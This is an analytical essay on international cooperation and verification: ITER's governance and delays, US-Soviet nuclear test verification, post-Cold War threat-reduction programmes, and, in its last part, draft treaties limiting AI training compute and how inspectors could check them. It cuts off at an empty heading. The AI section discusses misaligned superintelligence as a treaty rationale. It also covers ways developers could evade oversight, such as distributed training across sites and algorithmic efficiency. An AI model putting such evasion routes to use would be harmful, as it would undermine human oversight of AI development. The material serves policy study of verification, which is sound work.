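The United States left ITER in 1998. Its annual fusion budget had already fallen from a peak of about $600 million in the late 1970s to $232 million by the mid-1990s, according to *The ITER Decision and U.S. Fusion R&D* in Issues in Science and Technology. Åberg attributes the withdrawal to domestic finances and politics. The end of the Cold War had also removed one reason for taking part, and oil was cheap. In 2001 the remaining parties finished a new design at half the cost of the earlier one. They achieved the saving by giving up the aim of ignition, a state in which the plasma keeps itself hot without external heating.

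American experts then reviewed the alternatives and favoured ITER, and the United States rejoined the talks in 2003. China and South Korea joined the same year, and India followed in 2005.

### The 2006 agreement

France, Spain and Japan all wanted to host the reactor, and the dispute became linked to European opposition to the Iraq War. The European Union first chose the French site, Cadarache, over the Spanish one, and compensated Spain by putting the agency that manages Europe's contribution in Barcelona. Japan received more in return for giving way. According to a European Commission paper from 2006, it received work that Europe would otherwise have done, on components worth about 10% of the construction cost, and more staff posts than its share of the cost would justify. Europe also agreed to pay for joint fusion research with Japan.

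The seven members signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) in Paris on 21 November 2006, exactly 21 years after the Geneva statement. The agreement took effect on 24 October 2007. The main rules below come from the full text in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), and the cost shares come from Digi24's *Moscova rămâne în proiectul ITER, în ciuda sancțiunilor europene*.

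| Subject | Rule or practice | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Europe pays 45.6% of construction and the other six about 9.1% each | Six members get access to a machine they could not afford alone |
| Contributions | Members supply 85–90% of the value as goods and services, mostly components they make themselves | Most of the money stays in each member's own industry, and the central organisation is weak |
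| Inventions | Members license what they invent for ITER to each other, free of charge for publicly funded fusion research | Each member gets the knowledge from all seven programmes |
| Decisions | The total budget, cost shares and new members need unanimity; most other matters can go to a weighted vote | No member can be outvoted on its share of the cost, but changes are slow |
| Leaving | Members other than Europe may leave after ten years, but still owe their full share of construction | Leaving saves little money until the reactor is finished |

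The rules on leaving seem to have kept members in the project. During the design phase a party could leave freely, as the United States did. No member has left since 2007, although American support has wavered and, in McCray's account, the United States has threatened to leave more than once. Members may also have stayed because they had placed orders with their own factories, and withdrawing would have upset those companies.

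The agreement also does not require members to share trade secrets free of charge, except with the ITER organisation when it needs them to build or run the reactor. Nor does it require them to break their own export controls. Components must meet the agreed specifications, much as the docking systems did for Apollo-Soyuz. Article 20 requires members to use ITER's technology only for peaceful purposes, but it provides no inspectors. The members were willing to rely on a promise because a tokamak would help little in making a weapon.

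### Eighteen years late

When the members signed the ITER agreement, an American diplomatic cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate* put the cost at about $10 billion, with operations expected to begin by 2015. By early 2014, the expected completion date was 2020. The project estimated the cost at about €13 billion, while *Science* put it at €16 billion. An American estimate implied as much as $50 billion, which McCray thought far too high.

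In July 2024 ITER's Director-General, Pietro Barabaschi, postponed the first plasma from 2025 to at least 2033, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire : les startups privées sont-elles en train de doubler ITER ?* (2026). The target date for running the magnets at full design strength moved from 2033 to 2036. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026) gives 2034 for the first experiments, about 18 years behind the original plan, and puts the extra cost of the latest delay at about €5 billion.

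ITER's total cost is hard to express as a single figure because each member pays its own suppliers at its own country's prices. During the design phase, the parties invented an accounting unit to avoid arguing about wages and exchange rates.

Some of the waste comes from the rule that everyone should learn to build everything. Factories in Europe and Korea both make sections of the vacuum vessel, which holds the plasma and is the first safety barrier. Akko Maas, an ITER manager, told Åberg that any safety specialist would insist on a single manufacturer. Russia and China also make the same kind of magnetic coil. An evaluation in 2015 almost ended the project, and new leaders then revised the schedule.

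Other problems might also have occurred in a project run by a single government. In late 2021 a test found a leak in the thermal shield, which insulates the magnets. Stress from bending and welding, together with chlorine left over from silver plating, had cracked the shield's cooling pipes. ITER decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe and lifted out a module that was already in place. No country has built a tokamak of this size alone, so there is no national project to compare ITER's costs with. ITER's managers defend the arrangement as the only one that all the members would accept, which seems right given how the design talks went.

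### Russia's place since 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union shut Russia out of its main research programmes, and the particle physics laboratory CERN ended Russia's observer status, according to Realtid's *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare*. Russia is still a full member of ITER. The ITER agreement has no procedure for expelling a member, and according to the campaign site Leave Russia, the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, told members of the European Parliament in 2025 that Russia could not be excluded.

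ITER also needs Russian parts, including equipment for heating the plasma and the ring-shaped magnet at the top of the machine. Euronews (2022) reported that the magnet should have left Russia that May, but sanctions had closed European ports to Russian ships. It left in November.

Elena Lapenko, of the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group, argued in January 2026 that ITER gives Russia access to advanced materials and technology with possible military uses. She thinks CERN's example shows that Europe lacks the political will to act, rather than the legal means. The comparison is a little unfair, because Russia was only an observer at CERN and had no right to stay. Her concern about technology is more serious, because Article 20 relies on Russia to keep its commitments, although other members can use their export controls to withhold technology.

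Relations within the project have, if anything, become closer. In June 2026 Barabaschi signed a research agreement with Moscow's Kurchatov Institute, as ITER (2026) reported, and in July Russia's science minister visited the French site. By the end of that month workers had installed six of the plasma chamber's nine modules, the latest almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The ninth should follow in about a year. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reported in October that Europe had finished its last section of the vessel.

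Fusion research may not remain safe for rivals to share. The International Atomic Energy Agency listed 66 private fusion projects in February 2026, and the EU now treats fusion as a strategic priority. If a commercial reactor starts to seem close, ITER members will have more reason to keep their findings to themselves.

The ITER agreement expires in October 2042, and its last five years are reserved for shutting the reactor down. On the current schedule, that would leave about a year of experiments at full magnetic strength. The members can extend the agreement by up to ten years, but they must decide unanimously by October 2036, so Russia will have a veto.

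## The nuclear laboratories after the Cold War

The physicists who designed American and Soviet nuclear weapons first worked together in 1988, when each country set off an underground nuclear explosion and let the other measure it. Over the next 25 years, a halt to testing led to an expensive new programme at the American weapons laboratories, and American money helped Russia destroy missiles, guard uranium and pay its scientists. Arms control led directly to some of this work, but much of the joint work with Russia would not have happened without the collapse of the Soviet Union.

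### Measuring each other's explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited weapons tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not approved it. From 1981, the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, based on seismic waves recorded outside Soviet territory.

*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains that American estimates of the size of Soviet nuclear tests were too high. Analysts had based their method for calculating an explosion's size from its seismic waves mainly on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan weakens them much less, so the same bomb produces a bigger signal there. A scientific panel agreed in 1977 that the estimates needed correcting, but its correction was only about half as large as the data suggested.

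The seismic method also had a random error, which officials described as a factor of two. This meant that 95% of the readings of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Analysts could have reduced the error by combining different kinds of seismic wave. If each of Z independent methods has an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is:

F = e^(ln K/√Z)

Two methods with a factor of two each give 1.6, and three give 1.5. The government went on quoting two.

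President Reagan preferred to measure a bomb's yield with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments record how quickly it shortens. Analysts can calculate the yield from this speed and the properties of the rock. The Reagan administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, but an error of one metre in the measured distance can change the result by about 50 kilotons.

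In the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet teams made on-site measurements of two explosions, one in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The teams compared their results, and seismic stations recorded the explosions from a distance. Don Eilers, who worked on the American measurements, recalled in *Side-by-Side as Equals* (Los Alamos Science, 1996) that the two sides' data agreed well. In a statement after the second test, the White House said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and did not intrude on secrets (Reagan Library, 1988).

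But according to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX put the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the legal limit. Soviet seismic stations, whose method the Americans had called unreliable, put it at 140. The readings differed by no more than about 16%, which is within the error claimed for CORRTEX, so they do not prove a violation. They suggest that CORRTEX, though expensive, was no better than seismic monitoring at settling a dispute over a small violation.

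Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations used the dispute over verification to put off a complete test ban. CORRTEX works only if the host country allows drilling next to its bomb, so it can't detect a secret test. A Pentagon official who had just left the Reagan administration wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues saw this as an advantage. His account makes the charge credible, though other officials may sincerely have distrusted the seismic estimates.

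The cables could also pick up secret information about a bomb's design. Engineers from both countries spent much of the next two years developing devices to block this information, and the Senate approved the treaty in September 1990. Like the sensor for the INF Treaty, the devices eased the trade-off between transparency and security.

### From the test sites to the secret cities

According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, said the experiment's main result was the chance to meet American nuclear physicists. He told Eilers that he had once served on a committee for targeting American cities, and that this work would be harder now that he could picture the people who lived there. Mikhailov later became Russia's first minister of atomic energy and, according to Physics Today's *Doomed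 to Cooperate*, gave his scientists political protection when they worked with Americans. The article reviews a two-volume collection of participants' accounts edited by Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986.

Soviet scientists suggested joint research during the 1988 experiment and sent a written offer in 1989. In October 1990 Mikhailov took an American delegation to Arzamas-16, the secret city where the first Soviet atomic bomb was built. The US government did little with these offers until December 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up and President Bush feared that its weapons scientists would go to Iran or Iraq. The energy secretary, James Watkins, asked his laboratory directors how to keep those scientists at home, and Hecker suggested asking the directors of the Russian institutes. By the end of February 1992 the American and Russian directors had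 visited each other's laboratories.

Los Alamos and Arzamas-16 signed their first contracts that October, and in September 1993 they carried out their first joint experiment. In 1994 they began working to improve the protection and accounting of nuclear materials. By 1996 this work had grown from $2 million to $45 million and from one Russian institute to eight.

These contacts grew out of shared research as well as the test ban treaty. Max Fowler of Los Alamos and Alexander Pavlovskii of Arzamas-16 had been meeting at conferences since 1982 because both used explosives to create very strong magnetic fields. Joe Pilat, another member of the Los Alamos round table, warned against projecting later cooperation onto the Gorbachev years, and thought government policy had really changed only with the failed coup of August 1991 and the Soviet collapse. The long wait for an answer from Washington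 supports his view. Without the 1988 experiment, the laboratories would probably still have worked together after 1991, but they would have started more slowly and with fewer people who knew each other.

### The bargain that ended American testing

In September 1992 Congress passed the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment, which halted American nuclear tests until July 1993. It then allowed at most 15 tests, mostly to make weapons safer, and none after 1996 unless another country tested. The Soviet Union had begun its own halt in October 1991, and France had joined it. President Clinton extended the American halt and never used the 15 tests, so the United States has not tested since September 1992, according to the National Academies' *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations*.

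Clinton wanted a permanent international ban on nuclear testing. The three American weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) had traditionally opposed such a ban, and testing was central to their work. Senators considering a ban would want to know whether the laboratories could vouch for the weapons without testing. Victor Reis, who took charge of the Energy Department's weapons programmes in August 1993, wrote in an account for Los Alamos National Laboratory that his priority was to bring the laboratories together.

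Congress established the Stockpile Stewardship programme in its legislation for fiscal 1994. The laboratories would keep existing weapons reliable without testing them, and in return the government would pay for new machines and keep the laboratories open. In August 1995 Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on every nuclear explosion, however small. He said the laboratory directors had assured him they could meet the challenge (quoted in Department of Energy, 2015).

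This bargain had a precedent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the American military chiefs had supported the 1963 treaty on condition that the government maintain the laboratories and an aggressive programme of permitted tests.

Under the stewardship programme, scientists take weapons apart to look for signs of ageing. They also run subcritical experiments, which use too little nuclear material, or compress it too weakly, to start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The test ban allows these experiments, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Computer models combine the results with data from more than 1,000 past American tests to predict how a weapon would perform.

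The programme cost about $4.5 billion a year in the late 1990s. The Energy Department's wider budget for nuclear weapons work was about $19 billion in fiscal 2024, but much of that pays for rebuilding warheads and factories. In 1996 a Sandia computer built for the programme became the first to carry out a trillion calculations per second. Livermore's El Capitan, which became the world's fastest computer in November 2024, is more than a million times faster.

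The testing halt clearly shaped this programme by giving the laboratories more reason to make simulation the centre of their work, though they would have bought bigger computers anyway. The United States has never been a full party to the test ban treaty, so the effect came from the halt and the prospect of a treaty.

### The National Ignition Facility

The most expensive machine in the original programme is the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore, which opened in 2009 and cost about $3.5 billion. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, filling it with X-rays that crush a pellet of deuterium and tritium until the two fuse. X-rays also compress the fusion fuel in a hydrogen bomb, so NIF is much more useful to weapons designers than ITER, which uses magnets.

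NIF's managers had hoped to achieve ignition by 2012, meaning that fusion would release more energy than the lasers delivered to the target. NIF achieved it in December 2022, when about 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. On 7 April 2025, 2.08 megajoules of laser light produced 8.6 megajoules, a gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026). Livermore credited a better target and improved laser delivery. In March 2026, the laboratory still listed 8.6 megajoules as the record (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026).

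These figures count only the light that reaches the target. The lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the electricity grid for each shot, so NIF is far from working as a power station. For weapons research, the extreme conditions matter more than the net energy. Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, reports the first experiment to use fusion output for modernising the American stockpile, and adds that increased damage to the optics had forced a temporary limit on laser energy. In April 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration announced approval of a project to raise the peak energy, in *NNSA and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Advance Laser Upgrade* (2026). Livermore gives the increase as 2.2 to 2.6 megajoules.

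Disarmament campaigners regard the stewardship programme as a way around the test ban. The Western States Legal Foundation complained that the United States was spending billions to keep its ability to "maintain, test, modify, design, and certify nuclear weapons". They are partly right, since the programme preserved skills that a ban on testing might otherwise have eroded. But designers are much less likely to trust a radically new weapon that is untested, so the halt in testing still limits what they can do. Without the programme, the laboratories might also have kept opposing the ban.

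Livermore had been building fusion lasers since the 1970s and would probably have asked for a larger one even if there had been no test ban. The ban made it much easier to persuade Congress to pay for the National Ignition Facility.

### The Senate's rejection and the testing halt in 2026

President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty when it opened for signature in September 1996. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favour, 51 against and 67 needed for approval. Senators had debated whether the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing, whether it could catch other countries cheating, and whether the treaty would slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) was unfinished and the new computers were still far from their planned power, so supporters were asking the Senate to rely on an unproven programme.

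The stewardship programme and the halt in testing both survived the vote, although by then Congress's law no longer required the halt. *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament*, a Heritage Foundation paper that opposed the treaty, pointed out that Indian and Pakistani tests in 1998 had lifted the legal ban on American testing. Clinton and his successors kept the halt as a matter of policy. The United States had already carried out more tests than any other country, so a general return to testing would have helped its rivals more.

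By August 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it. It can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of them have not. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia, the ninth, revoked its ratification in 2023. Even so, countries have carried out fewer than a dozen nuclear tests since 1996, compared with over 2,000 before, and North Korea carried out six of the recent ones, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

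President Trump put the halt in nuclear testing in doubt in October 2025, when he accused Russia and China of testing and said the United States would test "on an equal basis". Russia replied that it would test only if the Americans did first. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that China had carried out a small test on 22 June 2020, probably inside a large cavity that muffled it. China called the accusation a lie.

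*US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports that the test ban treaty's monitoring organisation found nothing that looked like a nuclear test. However, its network can only detect explosions of at least about 500 tonnes of TNT, so a government could break the treaty with a smaller test that the network would miss. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, also found no conclusive evidence of a test. The treaty would allow on-site inspections, which might settle such a dispute, but only after it takes effect. Neither the United States nor Russia had announced a test by the start of September 2026, when the UN's disarmament chief warned that a single test could set off another arms race (*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, The Korea Times, 2026).

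### American money for Russian disarmament

In November 1991 Congress set aside $400 million a year from the defence budget to help the Soviet Union destroy and secure its weapons. The programme, officially called Cooperative Threat Reduction, is usually known as Nunn-Lugar after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. It helped Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus make the cuts to long-range nuclear weapons required by START I, a 1991 treaty.

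The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) gives these totals for 31 May 2013. The starting figures are from about 1994.

| Item | Starting number | Removed by May 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 |
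| Nuclear test tunnels and holes (sealed) | 194 | 194 |

By then the programme had also improved security at 24 weapons storage sites and helped destroy more than 4,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. For fiscal 2013 the Obama administration asked for about $880 million across three departments for such work in the former Soviet Union, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*.

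The scorecard overstates what American money achieved alone. START I already required Russia to eliminate many of these missiles and silos. "Deactivated" warheads had been removed from their missiles but not necessarily dismantled. But Russia was nearly bankrupt in the 1990s and destroying a missile safely is expensive, so without help it would probably have moved much more slowly and left more weapons poorly guarded.

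### Paying the weapons scientists

In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began work in 1994. Weapons scientists proposed civilian projects, and the centre paid them grants directly. Over its two decades in Moscow it spent more than $800 million and involved tens of thousands of scientists. American officials had a similar aim in the 1993 space bargain, which helped keep Russian rocket engineers employed at home.

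Critics said this money helped keep Russia's weapons institutes running. An institute can spend more of its own budget on weapons if foreign grants pay part of its staff's wages. In 2007 Congress's auditors examined a related Energy Department programme and found that more than half the scientists paid under the projects they reviewed had never claimed any weapons experience. Officials at ten institutes in Russia and Ukraine told the auditors the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. Hecker has also said that Russian nuclear scientists hoped their work with Los Alamos would help them win funds from their own government.

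Defenders of Western grants replied that without them, desperate scientists would probably sell what they knew. The best evidence for this comes from Ball and Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), which surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About 20% said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. But scientists who say they would consider such work may never take it, and more committed scientists may have been more likely to win grants in the first place.

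Russia was going to keep its main nuclear weapons laboratories open whatever the United States did, so the laboratories' survival cannot have depended on the grants. The programme made good sense in 1994, when some scientists were going unpaid. By 2007 the critics had the better argument, because the Russian government could afford to pay the scientists itself.

### Reactor fuel from warheads

Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested in October 1991 that the United States buy the uranium from scrapped Soviet warheads and use it as fuel in power stations. The United States and Russia signed a 20-year agreement in February 1993 for 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads.

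Russian plants diluted the uranium until it was too weak for a bomb but still suitable for a reactor. Each tonne of weapons uranium made about 28 tonnes of reactor fuel. Under the agreement, American monitors could check that the fuel came from weapons uranium, and Russians could check that the Americans used it peacefully. The first shipment left in 1995, and the last reached Baltimore on 10 December 2013, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Last HEU-LEU program shipment to leave Russia* (2013).

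The fuel supplied nearly 10% of American electricity. USEC, the American company that handled the purchases, put their cost at $8 billion (Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013)), but Russia earned about $17 billion from the deal, according to *Warheads-for-fuel U.S.-Russian program completed* (2013). Most of the difference arises because USEC paid for the enrichment work, while Russia got back an equivalent amount of natural uranium, which it could sell separately.

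Dilution was related to the denaturing that the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report had relied on but, unlike that method, it left uranium that nobody could use in a bomb without enriching it again. Russia has large enrichment plants and kept several hundred tonnes of weapons uranium, so the deal did not stop it from building bombs. It did eliminate 500 tonnes that could otherwise have been stolen. Because utilities bought the fuel, the programme, unlike Nunn-Lugar, did not depend on Congress voting money every year.

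### Why the joint work ended

The joint programmes survived several changes of president and many disputes. George W. Bush doubled their funding after the attacks of September 2001, according to Russia Matters, and in 2005 he and Vladimir Putin agreed to finish a set of security improvements by the end of 2008. By 2012 much of the work was complete, and Russia, which had grown richer from oil and gas, no longer wanted to be treated as a country in need of aid.

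In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement behind Nunn-Lugar, which expired on 17 June 2013. A replacement covered some work on nuclear security but dropped other parts of the programme (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *The Sun Sets on Nunn-Lugar in Russia*, 2013). The uranium agreement ended as planned in December 2013. Russia could get better terms by selling reactor fuel on the open market and did not want to extend the agreement.

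Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014 ended most of the remaining cooperation. The United States suspended many exchanges between the laboratories. In December, Russian officials told American officials that Rosatom, the state nuclear company, would no longer accept help with security at some of its sites, according to Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015). Russia left the science centre in 2015, as it had announced in 2010 that it would, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

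## Limits on AI development and how they could be checked

No agreement between rivals yet limits how powerful an AI system a country may build. Researchers have drafted treaties that would do so, and have worked out in some detail how inspectors could check compliance. Developing a leading AI system is a large programme, although private companies do most of the work. A company first trains a model by running thousands of specialised chips for months to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The company then runs the finished model to answer users' requests, which is called inference.

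### What an agreement could limit

An agreement could cap the compute (processing power) used to train a single model. It could limit chips instead, by restricting how many a country makes, buys or keeps in one place. It could also forbid certain kinds of research, or leave development unrestricted and set conditions only on deployment, meaning the large-scale use of a model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of such conditions. Developers might have to test whether a model makes it easier to build weapons of mass destruction, and hold back any model whose risks they cannot manage. States might also restrict models that specialise in military work, or promise to share access to their best models.

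A cap on training would stop every project at the same size, while a testing rule would restrict only models that fail the tests. A limit on chip production would slow all AI, including uses that nobody objects to.

Most treaty proposals so far include a cap on the computing power used in training. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. A later review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), describes such caps as a first filter for models that may be dangerous, and finds that treaty proposals generally set them lower than existing laws do.

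### MIRI's draft treaty

The strictest full proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that no one build superintelligence, an AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. They mainly fear misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend.

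| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Other training with more than 10²² FLOP | Allowed with approved methods, if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both agree in writing |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without oversight |
| Keeping chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s together | Allowed only at declared sites that inspectors can visit |
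| Research that could lead to superintelligence or undermine the checks | Banned |
| Making AI chips | Allowed only if inspectors can track every chip from the factory |

The draft's limits are low. Sixteen H100s, chips that many AI companies use, cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the middle of that year, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the draft, people could keep using these models but could not train them much further. It allows exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

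The United States and China would at first be the only members of the governing council, and each would have a veto. A technical body under the council could tighten the limits for 30 days in an emergency. Member states would have 120 days to find their larger groups of chips and bring them into declared sites. Companies would still own the chips, and most big data centres could stay where they are.

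Under the draft, anyone who broke the training limits without permission would count as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their purpose. This removes the need to judge intentions, as did the 1946 plan for an atomic authority.

Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, member states could use other means to disrupt the forbidden work, and keeping the chips at known sites would make them easier to disable. The draft also applies to countries that never sign it, which is one of its most radical parts because treaties normally bind only the states that join. Members would refuse to sell these countries AI chips, and could act against any that seemed to be working towards superintelligence.

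### Why compute is the favoured thing to count

Ideally a treaty would limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Inspectors can measure training compute, which is a rough substitute because more compute has generally produced more capable models.

Computing is also easier to track than electricity, which has too many other uses, or data and algorithms, which take up almost no space. AI chips are expensive physical objects, and a handful of companies control the main steps in making them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one essential type of chipmaking machine. China is developing its own suppliers, so this concentration may not last.

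A worked example shows how large a leading project might be. This is arithmetic with assumed round numbers and does not describe a real project. Suppose that a developer wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. This is about 40% of an H100's rated speed at a common level of precision. The number of chips needed is:

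5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000

If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the whole project needs about 200 megawatts. Intelligence agencies should be able to find a site like this from its size and power supply. Scher and colleagues think agencies can probably also find sites with around 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

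On the same assumptions, a training run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts. A very high limit on AI training might be almost as easy to check from a distance as the limit on battleships was, although seeing a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. MIRI's limit is so low that checking it would certainly require inspectors.

### What weakens the count

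Better algorithms are the most serious problem for a fixed cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. If that continues, matching a model that takes C FLOP to train today will take C/3ᵗ FLOP after t years. In the example, the number of chips needed would fall from 145,000 to about 5,400 after three years, and they would draw 7.5 megawatts. After a little under six years, a developer could train an equally capable model within MIRI's limit.

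That calculation assumes a past trend will continue, but progress may slow or come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computing by itself. MIRI's draft bans research for this reason. Without the ban, the technical body would have to keep lowering the limits until they covered ordinary home computers.

Distributed training, in which several data centres train one model together, makes the buildings harder to notice. The 145,000 chips could be split across 29 sites of 5,000 chips, each drawing only 7 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres.

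After the main training run, developers improve a model with further training, and newer models give better answers if they do more computing on each question. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports disagreement about whether a cap should count either kind of computing. The MIRI draft limits further training but lets people run existing models. This makes sense only if those models are safe to run, and the longer governments wait, the more capable the existing models will be. A limit on training comes too late if someone has already trained a dangerous model, and inspectors would then have to monitor how people use it.

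### What inspectors could check

Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of chips for several months. To show that all such work follows the rules, a state would confidentially declare its large groups of chips and what they are used for. Inspectors would check that the declarations are true and that the declared work is allowed. They would also look for undeclared work at known sites and for undeclared sites.

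Baker and colleagues describe six ways to do this. They call them layers because each could in principle cover all these checks on its own. The table gives their mid-2025 assessment.

| Layer | What it would detect | What it might expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Differences between a signed record of what the chips ran and what their owner declared | Little about the models if the features are secure, but chip makers might have to reveal their designs | Basic versions exist, but probably not secure enough for use between rival states |
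| Devices that read data passing between chips | Work that does not match the declaration | Models and user data, unless sealed equipment does the analysis | Needs development, and the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors for power use, heat and similar signals | More computing than the owner declared | Little from the sensors, but inspectors would also need to rerun some of the declared work | Needs development |
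| Whistleblower programmes | Secret projects and false declarations | Anything staff choose to tell, though the rules could limit the subjects | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | The same, through inconsistent answers | Secrets that slip out, though agreed questions would reduce the risk | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | The same, without the other state's help | Whatever the spies can find | Already in use |

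The first three layers would give the most precise evidence but are the least ready. Confidential Computing, a feature of some existing chips, lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without either seeing the other's data. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a trial of safety tests with the AI company Anthropic. A government would need much more protection against a rival state with years to study the chips. If existing chips proved unsuitable, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

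The last three layers depend on large projects being hard to keep secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Teams of this size are somewhat reassuring, although Biopreparat hid its work for years with a far larger staff. Its employees had no safe way to report the work, and a whistleblower programme would try to provide one. AI projects may also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

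Scher and Thiergart think that physical access can often make up for technology that isn't available yet. Inspectors could immediately begin visiting declared data centres to count the chips, and could install cameras to make sure none are removed. Chips might later report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world. This would reveal only their approximate location, so it would expose less information than a visit.

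To check that a known site is not training a large model, inspectors could use compute accounting. They would add up all the work they can confirm and see whether the remaining chip time is enough for a violation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site has 10,000 chips and inspectors can account for 97% of their time over 30 days. At the speed in the earlier example, the missing 3% is enough for about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, below MIRI's main limit. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same 3% is enough for 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. At large sites, inspectors therefore need much more precise measurements to enforce a low cap than a high one. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar measurement problem with the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests.

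Another method would limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. That slow connection would be enough to send out text but not to take part in a large training run elsewhere. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the company's code.

Scher and Thiergart also describe secure processors that could sit beside existing chips and compare the chips' activity with the declaration. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, but they expect most of the methods in their report to need years of research. Baker and colleagues found only modest funding for this work, with $4.1 million in grants for secure processors in 2024 and another $2–10 million expected for related hardware in 2025.

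Several of these methods would ease the trade-off between transparency and security by showing inspectors only whether a site complies with the rules. The sensor used under the INF Treaty did this for missiles. The problem is harder for AI because a model's weights are among a company's most valuable secrets, and a thief who copies them has the finished product.

### Whether AI is more like missiles or biology

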